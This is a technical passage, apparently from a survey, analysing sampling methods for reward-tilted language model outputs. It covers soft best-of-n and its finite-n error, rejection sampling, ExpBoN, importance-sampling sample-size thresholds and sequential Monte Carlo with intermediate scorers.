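The paper's test case has a binary reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the base model succeeds half the time and exp(β) = 3. Then Z = 2 and the target succeeds 75% of the time. With two candidates, soft best-of-n succeeds 100% of the time if both are successes, 75% if one is, and 0% if neither is. That averages to 62.5%, which is below the target's 75%. The same calculation applies for larger n.

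| n | Success probability | KL(T‖Q), exact | KL(T‖Q), paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.0077 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0.738 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 16 divides the exact divergence by more than four, whereas a 1/n rate would only halve it. The paper's formula, 0.25/n, also exceeds the paper's upper bound, log(1 + 0.25/n).

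The mistake is in the appendix. The fluctuation of the total weight changes Q/T by CV²/n, but the derivation treats this change as order 1/n² and drops it. Including it exactly cancels the claimed 1/n divergence.

The paper also gives a general lower bound of order 1/√n on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. That bound fails too. Its proof implies that, for large n, Q(x) is smaller than T(x) for every output, which is impossible because both sum to 1. The bound also contradicts the paper's bound on reward. With a binary reward, total variation equals the shortfall in expected reward, which the paper proves shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Phan and colleagues still quoted the 1/n rate in October 2026 without noting the problem.

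The faster rate may not help much at practical values of n. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β = 2, the leading term is about 80,000/n². Below n = 200 this exceeds 2 nats, the entire divergence of the target from the base model, so the approximation is not useful there. The 1/n² rate holds only when the batch is large enough for the average weight to be close to Z.

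### Rejection sampling is exact, at a random cost

Rejection sampling has no finite-n error, because it does not fix n in advance. It draws one candidate x from P and accepts it with probability

exp( β·( r(x) − r_max ) ),

where r_max is the highest reward any output can have. If it rejects x, it draws again. The probability of drawing x and then accepting it is P(x)·w(x) divided by a constant, which is proportional to T(x), so the accepted output is an exact sample from the target.

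Each draw succeeds with probability a = Z/exp(β·r_max), so the method needs 1/a draws on average. For the three answers, a is 0.254 and the average is 3.9 draws, but about 5% of requests need more than ten. The average equals the largest value of T(x)/P(x), which also appears in the worst-case lower bound of Rohatgi and colleagues, so methods that can only draw finished outputs and score them have little room to improve on it in general.

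Two practical problems remain. First, r_max may be unknown. Any upper bound can replace it and keep the method exact, but a loose bound wastes draws. Using 1 instead of 0.82 for the three answers raises the average number of draws from 3.9 to 5.6. Second, a developer who can draw only n candidates will accept none of them with probability (1−a)^n, and must still return something.

### Exponential noise instead of Gumbel noise

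ExpBoN, the method of Liu and colleagues, deals with both problems. It builds on another way to carry out soft best-of-n, which adds independent random noise to each candidate's βr and returns the candidate with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, each candidate is selected with probability exactly equal to its share of the weight. ExpBoN replaces the Gumbel noise with exponential noise of mean 1. Researchers in differential privacy already used this selection step to choose an option without revealing too much about the data.

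Exponential noise exceeds a level t with probability exp(−t). A candidate's noisy score therefore reaches β·r_max with probability exp(−β(r_max − r)), which is its acceptance probability under rejection sampling. So we can call a candidate accepted if its noisy score reaches β·r_max.

If several candidates are accepted, the rule returns the one with the highest noisy score. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amount by which an accepted score exceeds β·r_max has the same distribution for every candidate. The winner is therefore a random pick from the accepted candidates, each of which follows T, so the winner follows T too.

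If no candidate is accepted, ExpBoN still returns the one with the highest noisy score. The induced distribution is therefore an exact mixture,

Q = (1 − ρⁿ)·T + ρⁿ·R, with ρ = 1 − a,

where R is the distribution of the output when nothing is accepted. A developer does not need to know r_max to run the method, since it appears only in the analysis.

An output with the maximum reward always passes the threshold, so R never contains one. ExpBoN therefore undershoots as well. Liu and colleagues prove that its expected reward never exceeds the target's and never falls as n grows. They also show that, for any given batch, ExpBoN's expected reward is at least as high as soft best-of-n's at the same β. ExpBoN's divergence from P is also too low, by the argument given above for soft best-of-n.

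Both KL(T‖Q) and KL(Q‖T) shrink like ρ^(2n), which is eventually much faster than 1/n². For the three answers, ρ is 0.746. With ten candidates, R has a weight of 5.3%, KL(T‖Q) is 0.00036 nats, and the expected reward is 0.198. Soft best-of-n has a KL of 0.0062 nats and an expected reward of 0.173, while the target's expected reward is 0.206. The advantage is smaller with four candidates, where R still has a weight of 31% and KL(Q‖T) is 0.013 nats, compared with 0.024 for soft best-of-n.

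How useful this is for a language model depends on a. If only one candidate in a thousand would be accepted, then with 16 candidates the exact target has a weight of 1.6% in the mixture, and nearly every output comes from R. The mixture converges to the target exponentially in n, but slowly, because the base is close to 1.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two rules on real candidates. They had a small language model work through 60 mathematics problems, collected 64 candidates for each next reasoning step, and computed both induced distributions exactly, treating each pool of 64 as the whole base model. When they selected on reward alone, at both β = 2 and β = 20, ExpBoN converged within a handful of candidates, while the error of soft best-of-n fell much more slowly. But in a pool of 64, the best candidate has a probability of at least 1/64, so ρ cannot exceed 0.984. The real model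 can produce far more than 64 different steps, and the probability of its best ones may be much lower than 1/64.

### Stopping early in speculative decoding

The link with rejection sampling also allows early stopping when an upper limit on the scores is known. We can examine the candidates in random order and select the first whose noisy score exceeds the limit. The output distribution stays exactly the same, and the remaining candidates need no scoring. This would not work with Gumbel noise, because the probability of passing a fixed threshold would no longer be proportional to the candidate's weight.

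Liu and colleagues apply this to guided speculative inference (GSI), a method for making a large model's reasoning more efficient. At each step of a solution, a small draft model writes n candidate steps. The large model computes its own likelihood of writing each candidate, and a process reward model scores them. GSI then runs soft best-of-n on β times the reward plus the log of the ratio of the large model's likelihood to the draft model's. The ratio corrects for sampling the candidates from the draft model instead of the large one. If the selected candidate's score is too low, the large model generates that step instead.

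The new version, ExpGSI, uses exponential noise and stops early. The log-ratio has no known upper limit, so ExpGSI caps it at 0.45. In a calibration run, about 95% of candidates had log-ratios below this cap. The cap changes the target slightly, and drawing more candidates does not undo that.

The table gives average results on three mathematics and science benchmarks with 16 candidates per step. The first pair of models has 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the second has 1.7 and 14 billion.

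| Models | Method | Accuracy | Seconds per step | Computation per problem (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Soft best-of-n, draft model only | 58.1% | 1.05 | 1,182 |
| | Soft best-of-n, large model only | 62.5% | 1.84 | 1,258 |
| | GSI | 60.1% | 1.71 | 1,627 |
| | ExpGSI | 59.7% | 1.40 | 999 |
| Qwen3 | Soft best-of-n, draft model only | 54.8% | 0.71 | 2,183 |
| | Soft best-of-n, large model only | 65.9% | 1.34 | 2,565 |
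| | GSI | 61.0% | 1.50 | 5,769 |
| | ExpGSI | 61.8% | 1.05 | 3,169 |

ExpGSI uses 39% less computation than GSI with the first pair and 45% less with the second, at about the same accuracy. The saving grows with the number of candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math, it is 14% with two candidates, 23% with four and 31% with eight.

ExpGSI compares less well with the large model alone. With Qwen3, generating every candidate with the large model was four points more accurate than ExpGSI and used less computation, though each step took longer.

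Nearly all of the reduction in computation comes from stopping early. On one benchmark, the researchers also ran exponential noise without the cap or early stopping. Computation rose from 941 to 1,592 TFLOPs per problem, close to GSI's 1,679, and accuracy stayed within the variation between runs. The experiments show that ExpBoN can reduce the computation needed for selection, but they provide no evidence that matching the target more closely improves the answers.

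### Getting to the wrong target sooner

When the proxy reward is wrong, matching the target more closely can make answers worse, so Liu and colleagues suggest combining ExpBoN with methods that guard against over-optimization.

The binary example shows this in its most extreme form if the proxy has the two answers backwards and gives the bad one a reward of 1. The base model returns the bad answer 50% of the time. With four candidates, soft best-of-n returns it 69.4% of the time and ExpBoN 74.1%. The perfect sampler returns it most often, at 75%.

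Aminian and colleagues found that weaker selection can help with real reward models. They sampled answers from a language model with one billion parameters, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and had another language model judge the results. With the weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, but it fell less with soft best-of-n than with best-of-n. They varied β, which changed both the target and the sampler's distance from it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from undershooting.

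## How many candidates does a given target need?

A stronger tilt puts more of the target's probability on outputs that the base model rarely produces, so it takes more candidates to find them. With too few candidates, no selection rule can come close to the target, however good its scores are.

### A ceiling for every selection rule

Take any set A of outputs, such as all correct solutions to a problem. A rule can return a member of A only if at least one of the n candidates is in A, so

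Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^n ≤ n·P(A).

If the base model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 100 candidates includes a correct solution 9.5% of the time. No selection rule can return a correct solution more often than that, even with a perfect check for correctness.

For a single output, the inequality means that Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds n. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, and therefore

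KL(Q‖P) ≤ log n.

The ceiling is 2.8 nats for 16 candidates, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. With continuous rewards, best-of-n comes within one nat of the ceiling. Best-of-n returns the top-scoring outputs as often as the first inequality allows, and a convexity argument uses this to show that no rule can move further from P. When many outputs share a reward, best-of-n can stay far below the ceiling. In the example above, if the reward only separates correct from incorrect solutions, best-of-100 moves only 0.34 nats from P.

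Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, turn the ceiling into a lower bound on the error. Let A be the set of outputs with T(x) > n·P(x). The target gives this set probability T(A), and the rule can give it at most n·P(A). The total variation distance between Q and T is therefore at least

T(A) − n·P(A),

the part of the target that lies above n times the base density. If the target requires a correct solution 30% of the time in the example above, the error with 100 candidates is at least 0.2.

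They also show that a modified rejection sampler is close to the best possible in the worst case. It discards every output whose ratio T(x)/P(x) is above a chosen M and runs ordinary rejection sampling on the rest. Its error is at most the target's probability of the discarded outputs plus the probability that it rejects all n candidates. To keep the second term small, M must be smaller than n by a logarithmic factor. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) adapts this result to language-model alignment with a sampler that always accepts outputs whose ratio is above M. The first term then shrinks to the part of the target that lies above M times the base density.

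### Importance sampling

Statisticians face an old version of the same problem when they can draw from P but want averages under T. Importance sampling solves it by weighting the draws. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) reports that physicists first used the method in 1950 to estimate how likely nuclear particles were to penetrate a shield.

Each draw x gets the weight g(x) = T(x)/P(x), which corrects for how often P produces x compared with T. The average of g(x)·f(x) over the draws is an unbiased estimate of the average of f under T. Computing g requires the normalizer Z. If Z is unknown, one can instead weight each draw by exp(βr(x)) and divide by the sum of the weights, which is called self-normalization.

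Soft best-of-n returns each candidate with probability equal to its self-normalized weight, so the average of f over its outputs is the expected value of the self-normalized estimate. That estimate is biased when n is finite. For f = r, the bias is the undershoot in expected reward from the previous section.

### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate needs about

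exp( KL(T‖P) )

draws, and that this many are also enough.

Markov's inequality shows why fewer candidates are not enough. Let L be KL(T‖P), the average of log g under the target. The average of g under the base model is 1, so a single draw has g above c with probability at most 1/c. With n = exp(L − t) draws, the probability that any has log g above L − t/2 is at most exp(−t/2). But if log g varies little under the target, nearly all of the target's outputs are above that level. Almost all the candidates then come from a region where the target puts little probability, so no selection rule, weighted or not, can closely match the target.

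In the other direction, with n = exp(L + t) draws the expected error is at most

‖f‖ · [ exp(−t/4) + 2·√Pr_T( log g > L + t/2 ) ],

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under T. A similar bound holds for the self-normalized estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make these bounds tight, so they are of little use for choosing an exact n.

Both directions depend on the spread of log g under the target. For an exponential tilt, log g is βr − log Z, so its standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of the reward under T. If this spread is small compared with L, there is a cut-off on a logarithmic scale, with poor estimates when log n is clearly below L and good estimates when it is clearly above.

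Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each good or bad with equal probability, and the reward is the number of good ones. At β = 0.85 the target makes 70% of the tokens good. Then L is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 candidates. But the spread of log g is 3.9, so the range within one spread of L runs from 77 to 180,000 candidates. For longer texts, L grows in proportion to length and the spread only with its square root, so the threshold becomes relatively sharper, but it also requires more candidates than anyone could sample.

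*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this middle range undecided, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles it. The condition depends, roughly, on how much probability the target puts on outputs whose ratio g is comparable to n or larger. Nearly the same quantity appears in Block and Polyanskiy's lower bound.

Without the condition on the spread, exp(KL) can be badly wrong. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, a base model has a million equally likely answers, and the target gives half its probability to one of them and divides the rest evenly. The divergence is 6.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 500. But even a batch of 1,000 candidates contains the special answer only 0.1% of the time, so every selection rule has a total variation error of almost 0.5. The value of log g is 13.1 for the special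 answer and −0.7 for all the others, and its spread is larger than its mean. Block and Polyanskiy show that if we know only the KL divergence, the number of candidates needed to guarantee an error of ε can grow like exp(KL/ε), up to constants in the exponent.

Some evidence suggests that this is less of a problem for real language models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) uses samplers to estimate how often a language model produces a given behaviour, and compares the errors in these estimates with each sampler's divergence from its target. Samplers with lower divergence tended to have smaller errors (rank correlation 0.90).

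### Chi-squared and the largest ratio

Two other measures of the required number of candidates are common, and both are at least as large as exp(KL). All three summarize the ratio g under the target:

- exp(KL) is its geometric mean.
- 1 + χ² is its arithmetic mean, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of T from P.
- M is its maximum.

The chi-squared divergence governs variance. The average of g over n draws should be 1, and its variance is χ²/n. The bound log(1 + χ²/n) on the error of soft best-of-n, from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, uses the same quantity. So does the effective sample size (ESS), which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. ESS is n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. For large n, the sum of the weights is close to n·Z and the sum of their squares to n·Z²·(1 + χ²), so

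ESS/n ≈ 1/(1 + χ²).

The maximum M is the average number of draws that exact rejection sampling needs. The table compares the three measures.

| Example | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² | Largest ratio M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, β = 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Uniform rewards, β = 10 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Normal rewards, β = 2 | 7.4 | 55 | infinite |
| Normal rewards, β = 3 | 90 | 8,100 | infinite |
| 100 good or bad tokens, β = 0.85 | 3,700 | 2.8 million | 4 × 10^14 |
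| One special answer in a million | 500 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

With uniform rewards the choice of measure hardly matters, but for the 100-token text the largest measure is a hundred billion times the smallest. *PosteriorBench* explains that the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio, so a few enormous ratios can dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. The two criteria sometimes agree more closely. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) analyse samplers for very rare events and find that both criteria imply the same growth rates in the number of samples.

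Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that calculations based on variance often greatly overestimate the number of samples needed for good performance. Their argument is reasonable for the 100-token text if we only want the right order of magnitude. But exp(KL) candidates seem too few for a single accurate output from a moderate tilt. With normal rewards and β = 3, the lower bound on total variation error is 0.38 at n = 90, where n equals exp(KL). It falls to 0.14 at n = 1,000 and to 0.04 at n = 8,100, where n equals 1 + χ². Selection therefore starts to work at roughly exp(KL) candidates, but a developer who wants a close match needs a number closer to 1 + χ².

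### Normally distributed rewards

When rewards follow a standard normal distribution under the base model P, rewards under the target are normal with mean β and variance 1, as in the earlier comparison with best-of-n. The target's KL divergence from P is β²/2, and its chi-squared divergence from P is exp(β²) − 1.

The best of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. Best-of-100 therefore overshoots the β = 2 target, whose mean reward is 2, and undershoots the β = 3 target, whose mean reward is 3. The KL divergences fall in the same order, with 2 nats for the β = 2 target, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 4.5 for the β = 3 target. No selection rule has a higher expected proxy reward than best-of-n, so with 100 candidates every rule undershoots the β = 3 target.

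The crossover lies near β = √(2 log n), and the log n ceiling shows why. For any distribution Q and any β, the objective E_Q(r) − KL(Q‖P)/β is at most (1/β)·log Z, which is β/2 for normal rewards. Since KL(Q‖P) is at most log n,

E_Q(r) ≤ β/2 + (log n)/β.

This holds for every β, and the right side is smallest at β = √(2 log n), where it also equals √(2 log n). No selection rule can have a higher expected reward than this, so every rule undershoots any target with a larger β. At β = √(2 log n), exp(KL(T‖P)) equals n.

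The bound gives the right leading term for best-of-n, but it is a little high at practical sizes. The standard correction for the largest of n normal draws, used in the proofs of *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008), subtracts (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)). At n = 100 this is 0.67, but the average maximum is about 0.2 above the corrected value. The table gives the exact crossovers.

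| n | β at which best-of-n matches the mean reward | β at which it matches the KL divergence | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 4.29 |

Best-of-n overshoots the target's reward and divergence if β is below the first crossover, and undershoots both if β is above the second. Between the crossovers, as with β = 2.6 and 100 candidates, it has less reward than the target but more divergence.

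The mean reward of best-of-n rises very slowly as n grows. Reaching a mean reward of 3 takes about 440 candidates, and reaching 4 takes about 18,000. A modest increase in β may therefore turn a target that best-of-n overshoots into one that no practical batch can reach.

### When one candidate has all the weight

If β is too large for n, the weights degenerate, meaning that one or a few candidates get nearly all the weight. With 100 normally distributed rewards, the best candidate is on average 0.36 above the runner-up. With a gap of this size, the runner-up gets about half the best candidate's weight at β = 2, but only 3% of it at β = 10. Soft best-of-n then returns almost the same outputs as best-of-n, and raising β has little further effect.

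Bengtsson and colleagues studied this problem in weather forecasting. A particle filter represents the state of the atmosphere by many random samples and weights each by how well it fits new observations. The log-likelihood of the observations thus plays the part of βr. With d independent observations, the log-likelihood is a sum of d terms, so it is approximately normal and its standard deviation grows like √d. More observations therefore have the same effect as a larger β. The authors show that the sum of all the other weights, relative to the largest, is roughly

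√(2 log n) / β

in our notation, when β is much larger than √(2 log n). As this ratio approaches zero, the largest weight's share of the total approaches one.

In their simulations, n grew with the dimension d as d^2.5, from 316 samples for d = 10 to about 17,700 for d = 50 and 100,000 for d = 100, but the largest weight still moved towards one. The exp(KL) threshold explains why. In their Gaussian example, the average divergence between target and proposal is (d/2)·log 2, so the threshold is about 2^(d/2), which is 32 samples for d = 10, 34 million for d = 50 and 10^15 for d = 100. Observation noise with heavier tails slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

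They prove that in the Gaussian case the weights collapse if (log n)/d tends to zero, and the estimates are accurate if the ratio tends to infinity. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) makes the stronger claim that the sample must grow super-exponentially in the effective dimension. This looks too pessimistic for the Gaussian example, since the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that exponential growth is enough if n exceeds 2^(d/2) by a sufficient margin.

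*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) argues that importance sampling collapses in high dimensions only because distributions tend to be further apart there, which they need not be. Likewise, a long text is no harder to select than a short one if the target is equally close to the base model in both cases. But if the reward adds up over tokens and β stays fixed, the divergence between the target and the base model grows with length.

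### What the candidates cannot reveal

A low ESS is a sign of trouble, but Elvira and Martino warn that a high ESS does not imply that the method is working. In the example with one special answer in a million, a batch of 1,000 candidates misses the special answer 99.9% of the time. All the weights are then equal and the ESS is 1,000, the best possible value, even though the batch is missing half of the target's probability. The formula 1/(1 + χ²) would give an ESS of less than 1% of one candidate, but it applies only when n is large enough for the special answer to appear regularly.

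Other checks calculated from the weights have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis examined the common practice of estimating the variance from the draws and stopping once it is small. In the 100-token example, a typical text has a weight g of about 0.00016, although the average is 1. Almost all the draws therefore have weights near zero, and the estimated error stays fairly small even though the estimate is wrong. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which this check will very probably have been passed, whatever the problem. They prefer to average the largest candidate's share of the weight over many batches. This check detected the failure in the 100-token example, but they note that it also fails when a special answer is hidden.

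Sanz-Alonso's analysis explains part of the difficulty. The normalized weights of n candidates have a KL divergence of at most log n from equal weights, and a chi-squared divergence of at most n − 1. A batch of 100 therefore cannot indicate a divergence above 4.6 nats, even if the target is 50 nats away. The estimate from Phan and colleagues in the previous section is an average of this KL divergence, so it has the same limit. It still works for its intended purpose of bounding how far soft best-of-n has moved, but a developer cannot use it to measure how far away the target is.

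The paper's own estimate appears to have this problem. For normal rewards and β = 3.5, the paper estimates the chi-squared divergence by simulation with 10^8 draws and concludes that about 10,000 samples are necessary, but the exact formula gives about 173,000. The estimate is probably too low because the average of g² comes mostly from rewards around 7, and a standard normal draw exceeds 7 about once in 800 billion attempts.

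### Splitting a strong tilt into small ones

Sanz-Alonso suggests tempering as a way to reduce the divergence instead of drawing more samples. Tempering goes from P to T through a series of intermediate targets with increasing β, each close to the one before.

With normal rewards and β = 6, the target is 18 nats from the base model, and exp(18) is about 66 million. If we raise β by 1 at a time, each target is only half a nat from the previous one, with a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. A few dozen samples from one target are then enough to roughly approximate the next. More generally, the KL divergences of K equal steps add up to β²/(2K), so taking more steps reduces the total as well as the divergence of each step.

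Applying the tilt in steps is difficult because each step needs fresh samples from the previous step's target. Reweighting the same candidates by exp(r) six times gives each one a total weight of exp(6r), the same as applying the whole tilt at once. Copying selected candidates doesn't help either, because it adds no new outputs, so the best output is still the best of the original n.

The copies must therefore diverge between steps. One way is to make random changes to each copy that leave the current intermediate target unchanged on average. Another is to select while the outputs are still incomplete, so that copies of the same beginning can end differently. With either method, the returned output is no longer one of n independent draws from P, so the log n ceiling does not apply.

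## How does resampling during generation change the output distribution?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among outputs while they are still incomplete. It grows n partial outputs, called particles, together and from time to time replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones, which can then continue in different ways.

With the same n, resampling during generation can come far closer to the target than selecting among finished candidates. It can also do worse than a single draw from the base model, because the choice of which unfinished outputs to copy depends on a guess about how they will end.

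### The algorithm

SMC needs an intermediate scorer, a function ψ that gives every partial output a positive number. Write ψ_t for the score of an output's first t steps, where a step can be a token, a sentence or a stage in generating an image. Before the first step the score is 1, and for a complete output of H steps it is the true weight exp(βr). Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out the algorithm for language models. If the base model proposes each step, it repeats three operations:

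1. Extend each particle by one step drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight ψ_t/ψ_(t−1), the factor by which the new step changed its score.
3. Resample: draw n particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. The new particles start again with equal weights.

After the last step there is no need for operation 3, and the algorithm returns one particle with probability proportional to its weight. (If another model proposes the steps, each weight also includes the ratio of the base model's probability to the other model's.)

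The division in operation 2 makes the weights telescope. Multiplying the weights along one complete output gives

(ψ₁/1) · (ψ₂/ψ₁) · … · (exp(βr)/ψ_(H−1)) = exp(βr).

All the intermediate scores cancel. With unlimited particles, the population after step t follows the distribution proportional to P·ψ_t, and the returned output follows T for any scorer with positive scores. A score of zero would permanently eliminate a partial output. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) therefore treats the intermediate distributions as useful only for approximating the final one.

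With finitely many particles, the choice of scorer matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues show that the ideal score of a partial output is the average of exp(βr) over all the ways the base model might finish it. With this scorer, the intermediate distribution at step t is exactly the distribution of the first t steps under T. The same averages would allow exact sampling one token at a time, and they are just as hard to compute here.

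A process reward model usually estimates the average reward or the probability of success, not the ideal score for a partial answer. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a partial answer that succeeds with probability s has an ideal score of 1 + (exp(β) − 1)·s. At β = 5, a partial answer with a 90% chance of success should get about 8.5 times the score of one with a 10% chance. Scoring them with exp(βs) would make the ratio about 55.

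### Past the log n ceiling

Suppose the base model writes an output in 100 steps, each good or bad with equal probability. The reward is the number of good steps, and exp(β) = 3. Under the target, each step is good with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The target's KL divergence from the base model is 13.1 nats, so selection among finished outputs would need roughly exp(13.1), or 480,000, candidates.

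SMC with an ideal scorer needs very few particles. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact output distribution for examples of this kind in the proof of a lower bound. The steps stay independent, and each is good with a probability slightly below the target's. This probability equals the one from soft best-of-n in the earlier binary-reward example, which was 0.625 for two particles and 0.738 for 16.

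With 16 particles, the output therefore has 73.8 good steps on average instead of 75. Its KL divergence from the base model is 11.8 nats, well above the maximum of 2.8 nats for 16 independent candidates, and its total variation distance from the target is about 0.11. SMC still undershoots slightly because the selection at each step falls a little short of the target.

### Two openings and a scorer that confuses them

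Suppose an output can open with A or B, with equal probability, and the opening alone determines the final weight exp(βr), which is 1 for A and 3 for B. B then has probability 75% under the target. If SMC runs with two particles, both open with A in a quarter of runs, both open with B in another quarter, and one opens with each in the remaining half.

- Without resampling, this is soft best-of-2 in the earlier binary example, which returns B with probability 0.625.
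- With a correct scorer (1 for A, 3 for B), the result is also 0.625. Resampling a mixed pair draws B with probability 3/4 each time, after which all the remaining weights are equal. Nothing is left to decide after the opening, so the copies cannot make use of their head start.
- With a scorer that swaps the two values (3 for A, 1 for B), the result is 0.45.

In the swapped case, each particle drawn from a mixed pair is B with probability only 1/4. The two draws are therefore both A with probability 9/16, one of each with probability 6/16, and both B with probability 1/16. The last weights, exp(βr)/ψ, are 1/3 for A and 3 for B, so B is selected 90% of the time if one of each survives. This only partly corrects the mistake, because B can't be recovered when both particles are A. A mixed pair returns B with probability 1/16 + (6/16)·0.9 = 0.40, and the overall probability of returning B is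 0.25 + 0.5·0.40 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the base model alone.

So a scorer that has no effect on the output distribution with unlimited particles can make selection favor the wrong output with two. Let Ẑ be the product of the particles' average weights at each step. Zhao and colleagues show that Ẑ equals Z on average over many runs, for any number of particles and any positive scorer. Here Z is 2. When resampling a mixed pair leaves two As, Ẑ is 2/3; when it leaves one of each, Ẑ is 10/3; and when it leaves two Bs, Ẑ is 6. Runs in which B survives are rarer than they should be but have a larger Ẑ, so weighting each run by its Ẑ would correct the imbalance and give B a probability of exactly 0.75. A user who runs SMC once and takes one output gives every run the same weight, so this correction is lost.

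Golowich and colleagues use this to show that the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z. For the swapped scorer, the bound is 0.3125 and the true distance is 0.30.

It also suggests a repair, which is to accept each run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise start again. In the two-opening example, accepting with probability Ẑ/6 gives an exact sample from the target and takes three runs on average. In general Ẑ has no convenient maximum, so the acceptance probability has to be capped at 1, which leaves some error. They prove that this error shrinks exponentially with the number of particles if the scorer is within a constant factor of the ideal for every partial output.

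### How many particles are enough?

For ordinary SMC, the main guarantee of Golowich and colleagues has the form

TV(Q, T) ≤ √(C/n) · ( H + √χ²₁ + … + √χ²_(H−1) ).

C measures per-step coverage, the largest factor by which the target's probability for a next step exceeds the base model's, given the same beginning. χ²_t measures scorer error at step t, as the chi-squared divergence of the ideal intermediate distribution from the one the actual scorer defines. If C and the scorer errors stay bounded, on the order of H² particles are enough, rather than exponentially many in H.

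The χ² terms do not change if the scorer multiplies every score at a given step by the same constant, because resampling depends only on relative weights. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a process reward model rated partial solutions well above their actual chance of success on a sample of 128 mathematics problems. Overrating every particle by the same factor would do no harm, but exaggerating the differences between particles does. They found evidence of this too, as resampling weights were very uneven early in the solution.

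The guarantee is far too cautious to use for choosing n, the number of particles. In the example with 100 good or bad steps, where C is 1.5 and the scorer is perfect, the formula requires 1.5 million particles to bring the error down to 0.1, but fewer than 20 are enough. For real language models, the paper describes C as extremely large and essentially impossible to compute, so the theorem is better evidence about which factors affect the error than about the size of their effects.

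The same kind of example shows that even with a perfect scorer, the error can be of order √H/n, so the number of particles must grow at least like √H to keep the error from growing with length. This error has the same cause as the undershoot in soft best-of-n, but here the small shortfalls add up over the steps.

A variant that combines SMC with rejection avoids this. To fill the next generation, it picks a surviving particle at random, extends it by one step, and accepts the result with probability ψ_t/(η·ψ_(t−1)), where η is at least as large as any one-step increase in the score. It repeats this until it has n acceptances. No particle's weight is ever divided by a total that includes the others, and the H in the bound disappears:

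TV(Q, T) ≤ ( √χ²₁ + … + √χ²_H ) / √n.

With a perfect scorer, the error is zero even for one particle. In the 100-step example, one particle needs about 150 trial steps to produce an exact sample, whereas ordinary SMC with 16 particles generates 1,600 steps and still has an error of 0.11.

However, the variant relies more on the scorer. With two openings, two particles and the swapped scorer, it returns B only 40% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary SMC. Ordinary SMC undershoots the scorer's intermediate distribution as well as the target, which protects it slightly when the scorer is wrong.

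### Scorer errors that compound

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a scorer's quality by how consistent its scores are from one step to the next. With an ideal scorer, the score of a partial output equals the average score after one more step. The Bellman error ε is the largest departure from this equality, so the two values always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε. Zhu and Lu also assume that no single step changes the score by more than a factor of L.

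Their lower bounds cover any method that can only draw next steps from the base model and score partial outputs. If we know nothing about the scorer beyond L, reaching a total variation error of 1/3 takes time of order L^(2H/3) in the worst case. If we also know the Bellman error ε, the worst case is of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For H = 100 steps and L = 2, L^(2H/3) is about 10^20, while (1 + ε)^(2H/3) is about 570 with a Bellman error of 10% and about 2 with an error of 1%. These figures leave out unknown constants, but they show how much the worst-case time depends on the scorer.

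In the other direction, they prove that SMC reaches an error of δ with

n ≥ L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. If ε is of order 1/H, the exponential factor stays bounded and the cost is polynomial in the length. For the 100 good or bad steps, where L is 2 and ε is 0, the formula gives 32,000 particles for an error of 0.1. That is much better than the 1.5 million from the other theorem, though still more than a thousand times too many.

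The two papers' results are compatible because they measure a scorer's error differently. Golowich and colleagues allow the scorer to be wrong by a constant factor at every step and need only polynomially many particles. Zhu and Lu consider the Bellman error, a local inconsistency that can accumulate across steps, so a constant error can require exponential computation. With a Bellman error of ε = 0.1, a score near the start of a 100-step output can differ from the ideal by a factor of up to 1.1^100, or about 14,000. With ε = 1/100, the factor is at most about 2.7. Requiring ε to be of order 1/H is therefore one way to keep the total error within a constant factor.

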